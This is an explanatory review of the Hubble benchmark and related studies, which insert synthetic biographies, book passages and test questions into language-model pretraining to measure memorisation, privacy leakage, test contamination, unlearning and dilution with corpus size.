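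Other details are much harder to guess. If birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, a blind guess would be right about once in 18,000 attempts. The random identifier is practically impossible to guess, so it works as a canary inside a fairly realistic text. Because the details in a single biography vary so much in how easy they are to guess, a success rate averaged over all of them would be hard to interpret.

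### Artificial or natural text

Besides being new to the model, artificial text exposes no one when experimenters read or publish it, and they know exactly which facts it contains. When Wei and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the fictional biographies for a further experiment, a simple program could check that the paraphrases kept every detail. The court cases were harder to use. A date in a judgment may be a birthday or the day of an arrest, so Wei and colleagues could run only one of their several kinds of privacy attack on the cases.

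Synthetic texts are less realistic. Real biographies do not all follow one template, and few real documents contain a rare token chosen to be memorable. Measurements made with synthetic texts are valid for those texts, but applying them to a novel or a medical record requires further argument.

Natural text, such as a passage from a famous novel, may already be in the base corpus, whole or in quotation, and removing exact matches does not remove reviews and plot summaries. Similarly, one PopQA question is who wrote *Holiday*, and a model may be able to answer "Philip Barry" because of other web pages in its training data. Choosing at random which questions to insert keeps the comparison with held-out questions fair on average, since both sets are equally guessable. But training on the inserted questions improves accuracy less when the model can already answer many of them, so a small effect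 may not mean that the model learned little from the inserted text.

*Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses random strings that are already common in training data, such as cryptographic keys, file fingerprints and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate unlimited new strings in the same formats to serve as non-members. The existing strings work much like canaries in models that others have already trained, but researchers cannot set the number of copies, and testing random keys reveals little about how models memorise prose.

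Other researchers write realistic text about invented things. Wei and colleagues point to TOFU, a set of synthetic biographies for testing whether a model can be made to forget. Researchers add TOFU's biographies during fine-tuning, whereas Hubble inserts its texts during pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted texts about fictional but realistic entities during pretraining, then asked the model factual questions about them. It answered 25% correctly. Because the entities do not exist, the model could not have learned the facts from other web pages, but it may be able to guess some answers from the question's wording, as with Philip Kivikko's nationality.

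## Assigning copies and placing them in the training data

Once the texts are ready, the experimenters have to decide how many copies of each text the model will see and where in the training data to put them. The procedure that Wei and colleagues used for Hubble has seven steps:

1. Gather candidate texts in 16 sets, such as fictional biographies or passages from popular books.
2. Search the base corpus for existing copies. Delete web documents that match a longer text, and drop any short test question that turns up.
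3. Assign each remaining text at random to a duplication level of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies.
4. Shuffle the base corpus and cut it into training sequences of 2,048 tokens.
5. For each copy, pick a random sequence that has no inserted text yet, and a random gap between two documents in that sequence.
6. Put the copy in the gap with an end-of-text marker on each side. Trim the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the inserted text.
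7. Train a perturbed model on the edited sequences and a standard model on the unedited ones.

The ICLR 2026 version of Wei and colleagues' paper has the same procedure, counts and costs as their 2025 preprint. The changes are mostly to layout, with much of the analysis of particular kinds of text moved to appendices.

### Random assignment to copy levels

Trial runs with one-billion-parameter models showed that 0 to 256 copies covers a wide range of memorisation. The smaller sets of texts use only 0, 1, 16 and 256 copies, so that each level has enough texts.

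Researchers randomly choose how many copies of each text to put in the training data, and the number can be zero. Texts with 64 copies therefore otherwise differ from texts with 4 copies only by chance, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the extra copies.

For every text with 256 copies, there are roughly 2 with 64 copies, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with a single copy and 28 held out. Each such group accounts for 256 + 128 + 80 + 40 + 10 = 514 copies. Wei and colleagues made 818,000 insertions, which implies about 1,600 texts with 256 copies. The other estimates in the table follow from the same ratios.

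| Copies of each text | Relative number of texts | Estimated texts | Estimated insertions | Share of insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 45,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 10 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 8% |
| 16 | 5 | 8,000 | 127,000 | 16% |
| 64 | 2 | 3,200 | 204,000 | 25% |
| 256 | 1 | 1,600 | 407,000 | 50% |

About half of the pool never enters the training data. The 1,600 texts at the top level make up less than 2% of the pool but account for half of all insertions.

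### How many texts each level needs

Spread over 16 sets, these totals come to about 1,000 texts per set at level 1 and 100 per set at level 256. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 at levels 0 and 1, and typically a tenth as many at level 256. The reason is statistical. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

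For a model that is right half the time, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 5.0 points with 100. The number of questions matters a lot at level 1, because a single copy usually has a small effect. With 1,000 questions at level 1 and 2,800 held out, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an effect of 4 points would be distinguishable from chance. With only 100 questions at level 1, the effect would have to be about 10 points to be distinguishable.

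At level 256 the model has usually memorised the answers. If it gets 99% right, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099, and 100 questions give a standard error of 1.0 point. That is smaller than the standard error from 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy. Using 1,000 texts per set at the top level would also have raised the total number of insertions from 818,000 to about 4.5 million.

This saving depends on the task becoming easy with repetition, which does not always happen. When Wei and colleagues asked models to match a character description to the right username, the best accuracy was 34%. With 100 texts and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so small differences between models at the top level may well be due to chance on such tasks.

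The formula also accounts for only one source of chance, the choice of texts. A second training run with a different random order might give somewhat different results even with the same texts. Wei and colleagues trained one model per condition, so their error bars cannot include this variation.

### Removing copies that are already there

The copy counts are correct only if the base corpus doesn't already contain any of the texts. One existing copy hardly matters for a text inserted 256 times, but it doubles the count for a text inserted once, and it turns a text that was never inserted from a non-member into a member.

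Hubble's base corpus is a random part of DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages from which its makers had already removed duplicates. Wei and colleagues searched it with Infini-gram, an index that finds exact occurrences of any sequence of tokens. They used different rules for different lengths:

- For texts of 11 to 40 tokens, they searched for the whole text and deleted the web documents that contained it.
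- For longer texts, they searched for pieces half as long as the text, starting a new piece every quarter of its length, and deleted the documents that matched.
- For very short texts, mostly test questions, they kept the web documents and dropped the question if it appeared word for word. A short question can match many pages, and deleting all of them would have cost too much training data.

For a 200-token passage, the search looks for tokens 1–100, 51–150 and 101–200. A web page that quotes any 150 consecutive tokens must contain one of these pieces in full, so the search always finds it. A page that quotes 99 tokens never matches. Between those lengths, the result depends on where the quotation starts. Substantial quotations can therefore remain in the base corpus, even though complete copies do not.

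The search removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Wei and colleagues inspected the matches by hand and found nearly all of them genuine, so they deleted few documents by mistake. But inspecting the matches can't show how many copies the search missed. Exact matching misses paraphrases and any copy with a changed word in each searched piece.

Dropping test questions has a different side effect, because it leaves the questions that are less common on the web. Inserted and held-out questions went through the same filter, but the results may not hold for the most widely copied questions, which are the most likely to contaminate a commercial model.

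### Splicing copies into the training sequences

Developers train language models on sequences of fixed length. They join shuffled documents end to end, with an end-of-text marker between them, and cut the result into equal pieces. A document that runs past the end of one piece continues in the next.

Wei and colleagues inserted their texts into the training sequences after the shuffle. Adding them before the shuffle could have caused the standard and perturbed models to see the web documents in different orders. Apart from the inserted text and the ordinary text it displaces, the two models train on nearly the same material in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between them to the insertions.

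The edits were awkward because the training software stores the corpus as one long file of token numbers, with a second file that records where each document begins and ends. Wei and colleagues collected their editing scripts into a tool called TokenSmith, which can search, display, sample and change such files. They have also released the edited corpora, with files that map each position in the training order to its tokens, so anyone can look up what a model was trained on at a given point.

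Unlike ordinary documents, inserted texts are never split across two sequences. The average insertion is about 98 tokens (79.9 million tokens divided by 818,000 insertions). An ordinary document of that length would be split about 5% of the time, so keeping every copy whole probably makes little difference here, though it would matter more for a benchmark that inserted whole chapters.

The same insertions go into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and another of 500 billion. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one in training order.

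| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are inserted | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Share of sequences with an insertion | 1.67% | 0.34% |
| Training steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average insertions per step | 17 | 3.4 |
| Average steps between copies of a text at level 256 | 188 | 932 |

The last row is the number of steps divided by 256. Each step uses 1,024 sequences, or about two million tokens, so in the larger corpus the model trains on almost two billion tokens between one copy and the next. Both corpora contain the same number of copies, but the copies' share of the data is five times smaller in the larger one, which lets the experimenters test for dilution.

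### The trained models and their cost

The suite has eight core models, one for each combination of two sizes, two corpora and two conditions. Each of the other models changes one more factor.

| Group | Parameters | Tokens | Models | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 and 8 billion | 100 and 500 billion | 8 | Standard or perturbed |
| Timing | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 | Insertions in only one half or one quarter of training |
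| Single-domain | 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 | Only copyright, only privacy or only test-set texts |
| Paraphrase | 1 and 8 billion | 100 billion | 2 | Biographies and MMLU questions reworded for each copy |
| Depth | 1 billion | 100 billion | 4 | 8 or 32 layers instead of 16, with about the same number of parameters |

Wei and colleagues list four depth models on their release page but describe only two in the paper, probably because each depth has a standard and a perturbed version.

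Experimenters can compare inserted texts with held-out ones in a perturbed model. They can also compare the same text across the standard and perturbed models, although that difference partly reflects what the perturbed model learned from the other inserted texts.

Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, or about a day and a half on 32 of them. An eight-billion-parameter model took 7,620 hours, or five days on 64 chips. If processor time rises in proportion to the number of tokens, each of the two largest models would have taken about 38,000 hours. All the final runs would then total roughly 128,000 hours, about 60% of them for the two largest models. Trial runs and evaluation presumably account for much of the rest of the project's 200,000 hours.

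Repeating Zhang and colleagues' 400-model experiment with the Hubble model that takes the least compute to train would require about 450,000 GPU hours, more than twice as many as the whole Hubble project used.

### Keeping repetition from damaging the model

Repeated text can make a model perform worse on other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were fresh text and 10% were repeats of a much smaller sample. They varied the number of repeats by changing the size of the sample.

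Repeated data harmed performance most at an intermediate number of repeats. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed almost as badly as one with 340 million. A few repeats of a larger sample did little damage, as did very many repeats of a tiny one. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the model can just about memorise the sample, but only by using much of its capacity. The damage peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which supports this explanation.

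Repeated text harmed some abilities far more than it harmed average performance. When it made up 3% of the training tokens, it reduced a model's effective size, as measured by loss on new text, by at most 15%. On a test of copying, in which the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book appeared 11 times in a row, the same share made some models perform like models a third of their size. Repeated training text also weakened induction heads, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

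This matters for an insertion benchmark because a damaged model may memorise differently from a healthy one. Hubble's highest copy count is close to the harmful range for its smaller models. Hernandez and colleagues found that about 120 repeats did the most harm to models of around one billion parameters. But Hubble repeats far less text. Its texts at level 256 total about 160,000 tokens before copying, compared with 100 million for the harmful sample in the 800-million-parameter example, so memorising them should take up much less of the model.

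Wei and colleagues argue that Hubble's 0.08% share is safe because Hernandez and colleagues found serious harm only above 3%. This slightly overstates the earlier finding, since 3% was the lowest share tested and copying had already worsened at that level. Still, Hubble's share is nearly 40 times lower, which is a wide margin.

More recently, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared the loss of models trained on repeated data with the loss predicted for fresh data. The extra loss grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. Repeating a whole dataset involves far more repetition than inserting a few texts, but the result is a reason to check the large models as well as the small ones.

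Wei and colleagues used eight standard tests to check whether the inserted texts had damaged the models, giving each model five worked examples before each question. The published scores compare standard and perturbed models only at one billion parameters. On six of the seven tests scored by accuracy, their scores differed by at most two percentage points. On the seventh, the perturbed model scored four points higher with the larger corpus and five points lower with the smaller one, which looks like noise. The eighth test measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the perturbed models did slightly better on it.

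Some of the inserted texts came from two of the eight tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, so those two are weaker evidence about general ability. None of the eight directly tests copying, the ability that Hernandez and colleagues found was most easily damaged. The small share of repeated text is therefore better evidence than the test scores that Hubble's larger models are undamaged.

### Filtering and balancing texts with a model

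A different way to prepare and assign texts is to use a model that has never trained on them. von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, first trained a three-billion-parameter model on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They then used its perplexity to select excerpts from Project Gutenberg books:

1. Remove the website's standard notices, then cut part of each book into excerpts of 4,096 tokens.
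2. Score every excerpt with the FineWeb model and keep only the one with the highest perplexity in each book, since a low score may mean that the model already knows the text from the web.
3. Discard excerpts with a perplexity above 500. Most of these were indexes, glossaries or badly scanned pages.
4. Where two excerpts are close in meaning and also share many five-token sequences, keep only the one with the higher perplexity.
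5. Divide the remaining 33,720 excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 with almost equal average perplexity, and give each group a different number of copies, from 1 to 128.

The second step removes passages on which a model has low perplexity, because the model may have learned a famous passage from scattered quotations that are each too short for an exact-match search to catch. The filter also removes text that is merely easy to predict, so the remaining excerpts are harder to predict than typical prose.

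Balancing the groups by perplexity removes chance differences in difficulty that random assignment leaves in. If the loss on different passages has a standard deviation of 0.3, a random group of 100 passages will typically be easier or harder than the pool by about 0.03, which could hide a small effect of training. In von Arx and Dieudonné's groups, the average perplexity ranges only from 36.8952 to 36.8958. But balancing on perplexity doesn't balance other properties, such as a book's subject or age, which a random draw balances on average. Drawing at random among texts of similar perplexity would combine the two advantages. With Hubble, researchers can also correct for difficulty afterwards by subtracting the standard model's loss on each text.

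A more important difference is that every group has at least one copy, so the design has no held-out excerpts from the same pool and can't test membership inference. Its baseline is the FineWeb model, which von Arx and Dieudonné also used to pick the excerpts. Because they chose text that this model predicted poorly, another model might predict it better without having memorised any of it. Comparisons between the 12 groups do not have this problem.

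The excerpts also make up about 5% of the training tokens, above the lowest share at which Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition harmed models. Von Arx and Dieudonné report nearly equal scores on general tests for their two main models. The comparison between those models is therefore fair, but repetition may still have harmed both.

The design compares two ways of training. One model learned to predict text from left to right, as usual. The other learned partly by filling in the middle, a method that developers use for code assistants. The training software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so that the model has the text on both sides before it predicts the middle.

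To test memorisation, von Arx and Dieudonné gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated its chance of producing the next 32 exactly. The chance was at least 0.1% for 3,279 passages with the left-to-right model and for 2,230 with the fill-in-the-middle model. At 128 copies, however, the fill-in-the-middle model reproduced more passages. Its extraction rate rose roughly linearly with the number of copies, while each further copy added less for the left-to-right model. The fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to catch up when the target passages were longer.

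A likely reason is that the left-to-right model received an excerpt in the same order every time, whereas the other model received it cut at new random points and arranged differently each time. At a duplication level of 128, only the left-to-right model received 128 identical copies.

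## Measuring what the model has memorised

After training, the experimenters know which texts a model saw and how often, but they still have to decide what counts as having memorised one. Wei and colleagues use three kinds of test on the Hubble models. Dora Sloan, the fictional diver, attended St. John's College, and the tests would check for that detail as follows:

- Loss on the text. The experimenters run the whole biography through the model and record the average loss. The model writes nothing. If the loss is lower than on held-out biographies by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of memorisation.
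- Choice of the lowest-loss candidate. They give the model the words "Dora Sloan is an alumni of" followed by each of ten universities in turn. The university with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer, so a blind guess is right 10% of the time.
- Generation of the continuation. They give the model the same words with no candidates, let it write a fixed number of tokens, and check whether "St. John's College" appears in the output.

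The tests can disagree about the same fact. Suppose training raises the probability of "St. John's College" after that prompt from 0.0001 to 0.01. The college is now 100 times as likely, so the loss on that part of the text falls. The choice test will also succeed if the other nine universities all have probabilities below 0.01. But the generation test will probably fail, because the model will write something else 99 times in 100.

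The tests also need different kinds of access to the model. The first two use the model's probabilities, which Wei and colleagues assume an attacker can obtain through a programming interface. Someone who sees only the text the model generates can run only the generation test.

### Passages and paraphrases

Wei and colleagues measured the model's loss on the inserted passages and tested whether it could reproduce them. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 100 tokens it generated with the original.

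Whether the model counts as having memorised the Wikipedia passages depends on the measure. In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 4 copies of a passage lowered the loss significantly, but differences in exact reproduction began to appear only at 16 copies.

Exact reproduction is a demanding test because a single wrong token fails it. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce 100 correct tokens in a row for about 0.6% of passages. At 99% per token, it will do so for 37%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about a passage while its exact-match score stays near zero, and the score can then rise steeply.

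Wei and colleagues also used a more lenient score, ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for words that occur in the same order in both texts, even with other words between them. A copy with one changed comma gets a high score, although the exact-match test would reject it. But any two English passages share some common words in the same order, so a score is evidence of memorisation only if it exceeds the score for held-out passages.

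Researchers can also calculate the chance of exact reproduction from the model's probabilities, as von Arx and Dieudonné did with their threshold of 0.1%. A test based on a single output would miss nearly all passages near that threshold, but an attacker who could try thousands of times would probably obtain them.

Wei and colleagues conclude that numerical measures are unlikely to settle copyright disputes on their own. In the result for 4 copies, for example, the measurements are compatible, but choosing between them is a legal question. A court that looked for text that is straightforward to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect courts to do, would find nothing in this test, while one that treated any trace of the passage in the model as a copy would find evidence of one.

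The paraphrase pairs also test memory for wording. A pair might be "Profits at the firm rose 4% last year" and "Last year the firm's profits increased by 4%". The model trains on one sentence from each pair and passes if it assigns that sentence the higher probability. In one of the two sets, a program made many of the paraphrases by swapping words, so the sentences in a pair can be almost identical.

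The models first showed a preference for the inserted sentence at 4 copies, the same number at which the Wikipedia passages became detectable from their loss. A single copy may also have had an effect too small to detect. With 1,000 pairs the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true preference of 51% or 52%.

Longer sentences usually have lower probabilities, so Wei and colleagues repeated the test with the scores divided by length. The trends changed little, as they should with random insertion, because the inserted sentence is the longer one in about half the pairs.

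The one-billion-parameter models memorised popular and unpopular books about equally well. The eight-billion-parameter models reproduced slightly more from the popular books and assigned those passages slightly higher probabilities.

Even the small gap may not be a difference in memorisation, because a model trained on text about a famous novel's characters may find a passage from the novel easier to predict without any inserted copies. Subtracting the standard model's loss on each passage would correct for this. The number of downloads is also a rough guide to how much text about a book a web corpus contains, so the small gap is weak evidence against the idea that related text helps memorisation.

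### Attacks on the biographies

The biographies allow a more detailed test because the experimenters can vary how much the attacker already knows. Wei and colleagues used four prompts. The table shows how an attacker would use each one to find Dora's university.

| What the attacker knows | Prompt | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the university | The full biography, with each candidate in the gap | Choice |
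| Everything before the university | The sentences on nationality and birthplace, then "Dora is an alumni of" | Choice or generation |
| Name and nationality | The sentence on nationality, then "Dora is an alumni of" | Choice or generation |
| Name only | "Dora Sloan is an alumni of" | Choice or generation |

Most details have ten candidates, and email addresses have fifteen. Wei and colleagues scored generated answers in two ways. Under the lenient score, an output is correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, while under the strict score it must begin with the right answer.

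More context made the attacks more successful. With the most detailed prompts, accuracy was close to 100% after just 16 copies in the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but it fell considerably when the attacker had only the name. Choosing the answer from a list was also easier than generating it.

The figure of nearly 100% is good evidence of memorisation but a poor estimate of the danger to a real person, because the attacker needs most of the biography in its original wording to achieve it. Someone who already has Dora's birthplace, email address and identifier gains little by learning where she studied. The name-only prompt is closer to what a stranger would try.

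Short prompts are difficult partly because of their wording. In every copy of Dora's biography, her date of birth comes after her university, so a prompt that jumps from her nationality to her date of birth is a sequence that never appeared in training. Short prompts skip more text when the detail comes later in the biography, and success with the name-and-nationality prompt generally declined for later details. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies did better from the name alone at high duplication levels, which also suggests that fixed wording was part of the problem.

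Three details did not fit the general pattern:

- Occupations were unusually hard to pick from a list. Given only the name and nationality, the models chose the right one less than half the time, even at high duplication levels where they chose most other details almost perfectly.
- Email addresses were easy to recover with every prompt, although they come late in the biography. Wei and colleagues made the wrong candidates very similar to the right address, but the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens still picked correctly 86% of the time for highly duplicated biographies.
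- Identifiers come last, yet the models could pick them from a list and could write them out after the full preceding text. With only the name, they could not write them at all and produced a generic statement instead.

The result for occupations may come from the choice test. Some occupations are much more common than others, so the model may assign "Dora is a singer" a higher probability than "Dora is a competitive diver" for reasons unrelated to Dora. A short prompt contains less text to counteract this bias. Email addresses may be easier to predict. Dora's is dora@gmail.com, and a model that has learned this pattern can guess much of it from the first name in the prompt.

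The identifier is practically impossible to guess, so a model that can write it out after a longer prompt has memorised it, even though the model doesn't produce it when prompted with only the name.

Wei and colleagues could run only one attack on the court cases, in which the model is given all the text before a personal detail and has to generate the detail. The results were similar to those for the fictional biographies, which suggests that the high success rates do not depend on the biographies' fixed template. It is unclear whether they would hold for short prompts about real people.

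### Indirect leaks from chats

Wei and colleagues left the character descriptions out of the Personachat training data, then tested whether a model could link a username to its description, such as FloodBassoon371 to a dancer who hates country music. They gave the model either a username and ten possible descriptions or a description and ten possible usernames.

When the models had to pick the description from the username, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance. When they had to pick the username from the description, the best accuracy was 34%, which the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens achieved for chats with 64 copies. The prompt for this second test began with a request to "tell me a bit about yourself", followed by the description as the user's reply.

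The choice test can give different results depending on whether the model has to pick a description for a username or a username for a description. Suppose the dancer's description has a log-probability of −60 after the right username, FloodBassoon371, and −62 after any other. Suppose also that a blander description, about liking dogs and pizza, has a log-probability of −50 after every username. When the model has to pick a description for FloodBassoon371, it picks the bland one, whose log-probability is higher by 10. When it has to pick a username for the dancer's description, it picks the right one, because the test only compares that description's log-probability after each username, and this is higher by 2 after FloodBassoon371.

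This is probably only part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues also tried subtracting each description's log-probability without the username, which should remove the advantage of bland text, but they still describe accuracy on this task as close to chance.

Memorising the chat may even make the test harder. As the models memorised the chats more strongly, they assigned lower probabilities to the descriptions, especially the smaller models. This is plausibly because a model that has memorised FloodBassoon371's messages assigns high probability to those exact words after the username, which leaves less for anything else, including an accurate description of the same person.

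The 34% figure is the highest across several models, prompts and copy levels, so luck may have contributed to it. But if the set has about 200 chats at that copy level, in line with Hubble's overall averages, the standard error is only about 3 points, and chance alone could not plausibly raise 10% to 34%.

### Why a failed test proves little

Wei and colleagues describe all of their tests as lower bounds on memorisation. Someone who tried only the name-only prompt would wrongly conclude that the models had not memorised Dora's identifier, and someone who tested the chats only from username to description would wrongly conclude that almost nothing had leaked. In each case, a small change to the prompt revealed memorisation that the first test had missed.

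A successful test gives a lower bound on memorisation only after we subtract the success rate for held-out people, which shows how much the model could have guessed. A better prompt might raise this bound, but a failed attempt with a worse prompt doesn't lower it.

Comparisons between types of information need similar care. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model may memorise one fact in a document but not another, and that research should account for differences between types of personal data. The first claim is probably true in general. But the low score for occupations and the high score for emails may partly reflect the candidates and prompts the experimenters used, so the scores do not reliably rank how well models store each type. Comparisons of the same detail at different copy levels are safer, because only the number of copies changes.

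### Test questions

The test questions have a detectable effect with fewer copies than the passages do. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. On PopQA the model must generate an answer that matches the correct one exactly, apart from capitalisation, while on HellaSwag and PIQA it chooses between candidates.

The question tests require much less of the model than reciting a passage does, so they do not necessarily show that one copy leaves a stronger trace of a question than of a passage. A PopQA answer is usually a few tokens long, compared with 100 tokens for a recited passage. PIQA has only two candidate answers per question, and when they are almost equally likely, a very small change in probability is enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

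For questions with candidates, the accuracy also depends on how the experimenters compare the losses. If $q$ is the question and $a$ a candidate answer, Wei and colleagues report up to three scores:

$$\log p(a \mid q) \qquad\quad \frac{\log p(a \mid q)}{\text{bytes}(a)} \qquad\quad \log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a)$$

The first score is the plain log-probability of the answer, which tends to favour short answers. The second divides this log-probability by the answer's length in bytes, which is about the same as its length in characters. The third subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just for being common. Under each score, the model's answer is the candidate with the highest value.

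Suppose one continuation in a HellaSwag question has 10 characters and a log-probability of −6, and another has 50 characters and a log-probability of −20. Scoring by total log-probability selects the short continuation. Dividing by the number of characters gives −0.6 for the short one and −0.4 for the long one, so the same model's answer changes to the long one.

Training on some of a test's questions did little to improve accuracy on the rest. Wei and colleagues compared the perturbed models with the standard models on questions that neither had seen. The perturbed models were slightly more accurate on PopQA and less accurate on WinoGrande. On HellaSwag, they were slightly more accurate under some scoring methods and less accurate under others. They did no better than the standard models on the remaining tests.

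The small gain on PopQA could come from learning the format. A model trained on many PopQA questions followed by short answers is more likely to give short answers, which can raise its exact-match score even if it has learned no new facts. The mixed results on HellaSwag are best read as no clear effect, since their direction depends on the scoring rule.

WinoGrande tests more directly whether a model has learned anything beyond the inserted text, because its questions come in pairs with opposite answers. A well-known question of this kind is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large", where the answer is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Wei and colleagues inserted at most one question from each pair, so they could use the other to test the model's understanding.

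The perturbed models did worse on the partners of inserted questions than on questions from pairs they had never seen. A model that had learned how to solve the inserted question should have done better on its partner, or at least no worse. The model probably learned in training to put "trophy" in the gap and repeats that answer on the partner, where it is wrong, because the wording is almost identical.

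Changing the format caused a similar failure. Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande questions with their correct answers into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the model on the completed sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. Similarly, models trained only on reworded MMLU questions scored no better than chance on the originals.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a small number of test questions in pretraining is not enough to teach the task, so the model only memorises them. The WinoGrande results support this, but they come from a single test, whose questions are in unusually similar pairs with opposite answers. Questions on a factual test such as PopQA are not paired this way, and a model that memorises an answer may be able to use the fact elsewhere.

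The results suggest a way for developers to check a suspiciously high score. If a model does well on the published questions but much worse on versions with a changed word or format, it has probably memorised some of the originals. However, a model may also do worse on a new format because the format is harder. Hubble's held-out questions make it possible to measure how much harder it is, but developers testing a commercial model usually don't have a comparable set.

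Even on MUNCH, the metaphor test that was too easy for the standard models, accuracy rose on questions with more than 16 copies.

### Removing memorised texts

Wei and colleagues also used the inserted texts to test machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effects of chosen texts from a finished model without retraining it. They took passages from unpopular books and fictional biographies, each inserted 256 times, and divided each set into a half to remove and a half to keep. An ideal method would make their largest perturbed model perform like the standard model on the texts to remove, without changing its performance on the texts to keep or on held-out texts. None of the three methods they tried, each under a range of settings, achieved this. All of them reduced memorisation of the texts to remove but also harmed performance on the other two groups. SatImp came closest. The general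 result was the same when they gave the methods the texts to keep as examples of what to preserve, instead of unrelated Wikipedia articles. *SHRED* (2026) has since used the same two sets to test a newer method. Even a method that reached the target on these measures might not have erased the texts, because a low score after unlearning is only a lower bound on what remains. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that, on other benchmarks, unlearning does not make models forget when tokens are drawn at random.

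## How copies, corpus size and timing change memorisation

Hubble's main comparison inserts the same texts, with the same number of copies of each, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorisation with the larger corpus, an effect known as dilution, on nearly every test across book passages, biographies and test questions. They conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. In their example, a password appears once in each of two corpora, and a model memorises it better from the smaller one.

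### Copies per billion tokens

The claim about relative frequency goes further than the result. The table converts Hubble's copy counts into copies per billion tokens.

| Copies of each text | Per billion, 100-billion-token corpus | Per billion, 500-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.128 |
| 256 | 2.56 | 0.512 |

Each copy count is four times the previous one, and the larger corpus is five times the size of the smaller. Each count in the larger corpus therefore gives almost the same relative frequency as the next lower count in the smaller one. If only relative frequency mattered, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens should have slightly less effect than 16 copies in 100 billion.

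Wei and colleagues compare the corpora at equal copy counts, which shows that a larger corpus weakens memorisation but not that it does so in proportion to its size. For example, if 64 copies in the larger corpus had the same effect as 40 in the smaller one, memorisation would still be weaker at equal counts, but relative frequency would not correctly predict how much weaker.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted between 4 and 144 copies of questions from seven test sets into training data and held out 10,000 other questions. They measured contamination as the accuracy on inserted questions minus the accuracy on held-out ones. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 15 percentage points when the corpus had 2.5 billion tokens and by 18 points when it had 5 billion, but had no detectable effect when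 it had 37 billion.

If the effect depended only on a text's relative frequency, 12 copies in 5 billion tokens should act like 6 copies in 2.5 billion. In the smaller corpus, 4 copies had an effect of 6 points and 12 had an effect of 15, so the expected effect lies between those values, well below the 18 points observed. The rise from 15 to 18 may be noise, but doubling the corpus clearly didn't halve the effect. Dilution was strong only across a much wider range of corpus sizes.

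For a fixed number of copies, a larger corpus lowers a text's frequency and also gives the model more training steps in which it can forget the text. In Hubble, a text inserted once has, on average, 24,000 training steps after it in the smaller corpus and 119,000 in the larger. Even for a text with 256 copies, the last copy typically comes about 190 steps before the end of training in the smaller corpus and 930 in the larger.

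The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, also falls more slowly in the longer run. In both runs it rises to 0.0004 during a short warm-up and then falls to 0.00004 by the end. At step 24,000 it is about halfway down in the shorter run and still near its peak in the longer one. This difference probably matters less than the extra steps, because copies scattered over a whole run are trained on at nearly the same mix of high and low learning rates with either corpus.

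### Model size and depth

Larger models memorise more at the same number of copies. With the 500-billion-token corpus, Wei and colleagues found stronger memorisation in the eight-billion-parameter model than in the one-billion-parameter model on every task, and could detect it at fewer copies. For biographies with 16 copies, the loss attack has an AUC of 0.90 on the larger model and 0.70 on the smaller. The larger model is also better at predicting text it has never seen, but this doesn't fully explain the gap between the perturbed models.

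Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern with test questions. When every model trained on seven billion tokens, 4 copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters and by 20 at 1.6 billion. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that contamination had a larger effect in larger models, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together. A larger model memorises more, but a larger corpus dilutes the inserted texts, which reduces memorisation. Bordt and colleagues tested the combined effect with models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. The last two columns give the gain in accuracy over held-out questions.

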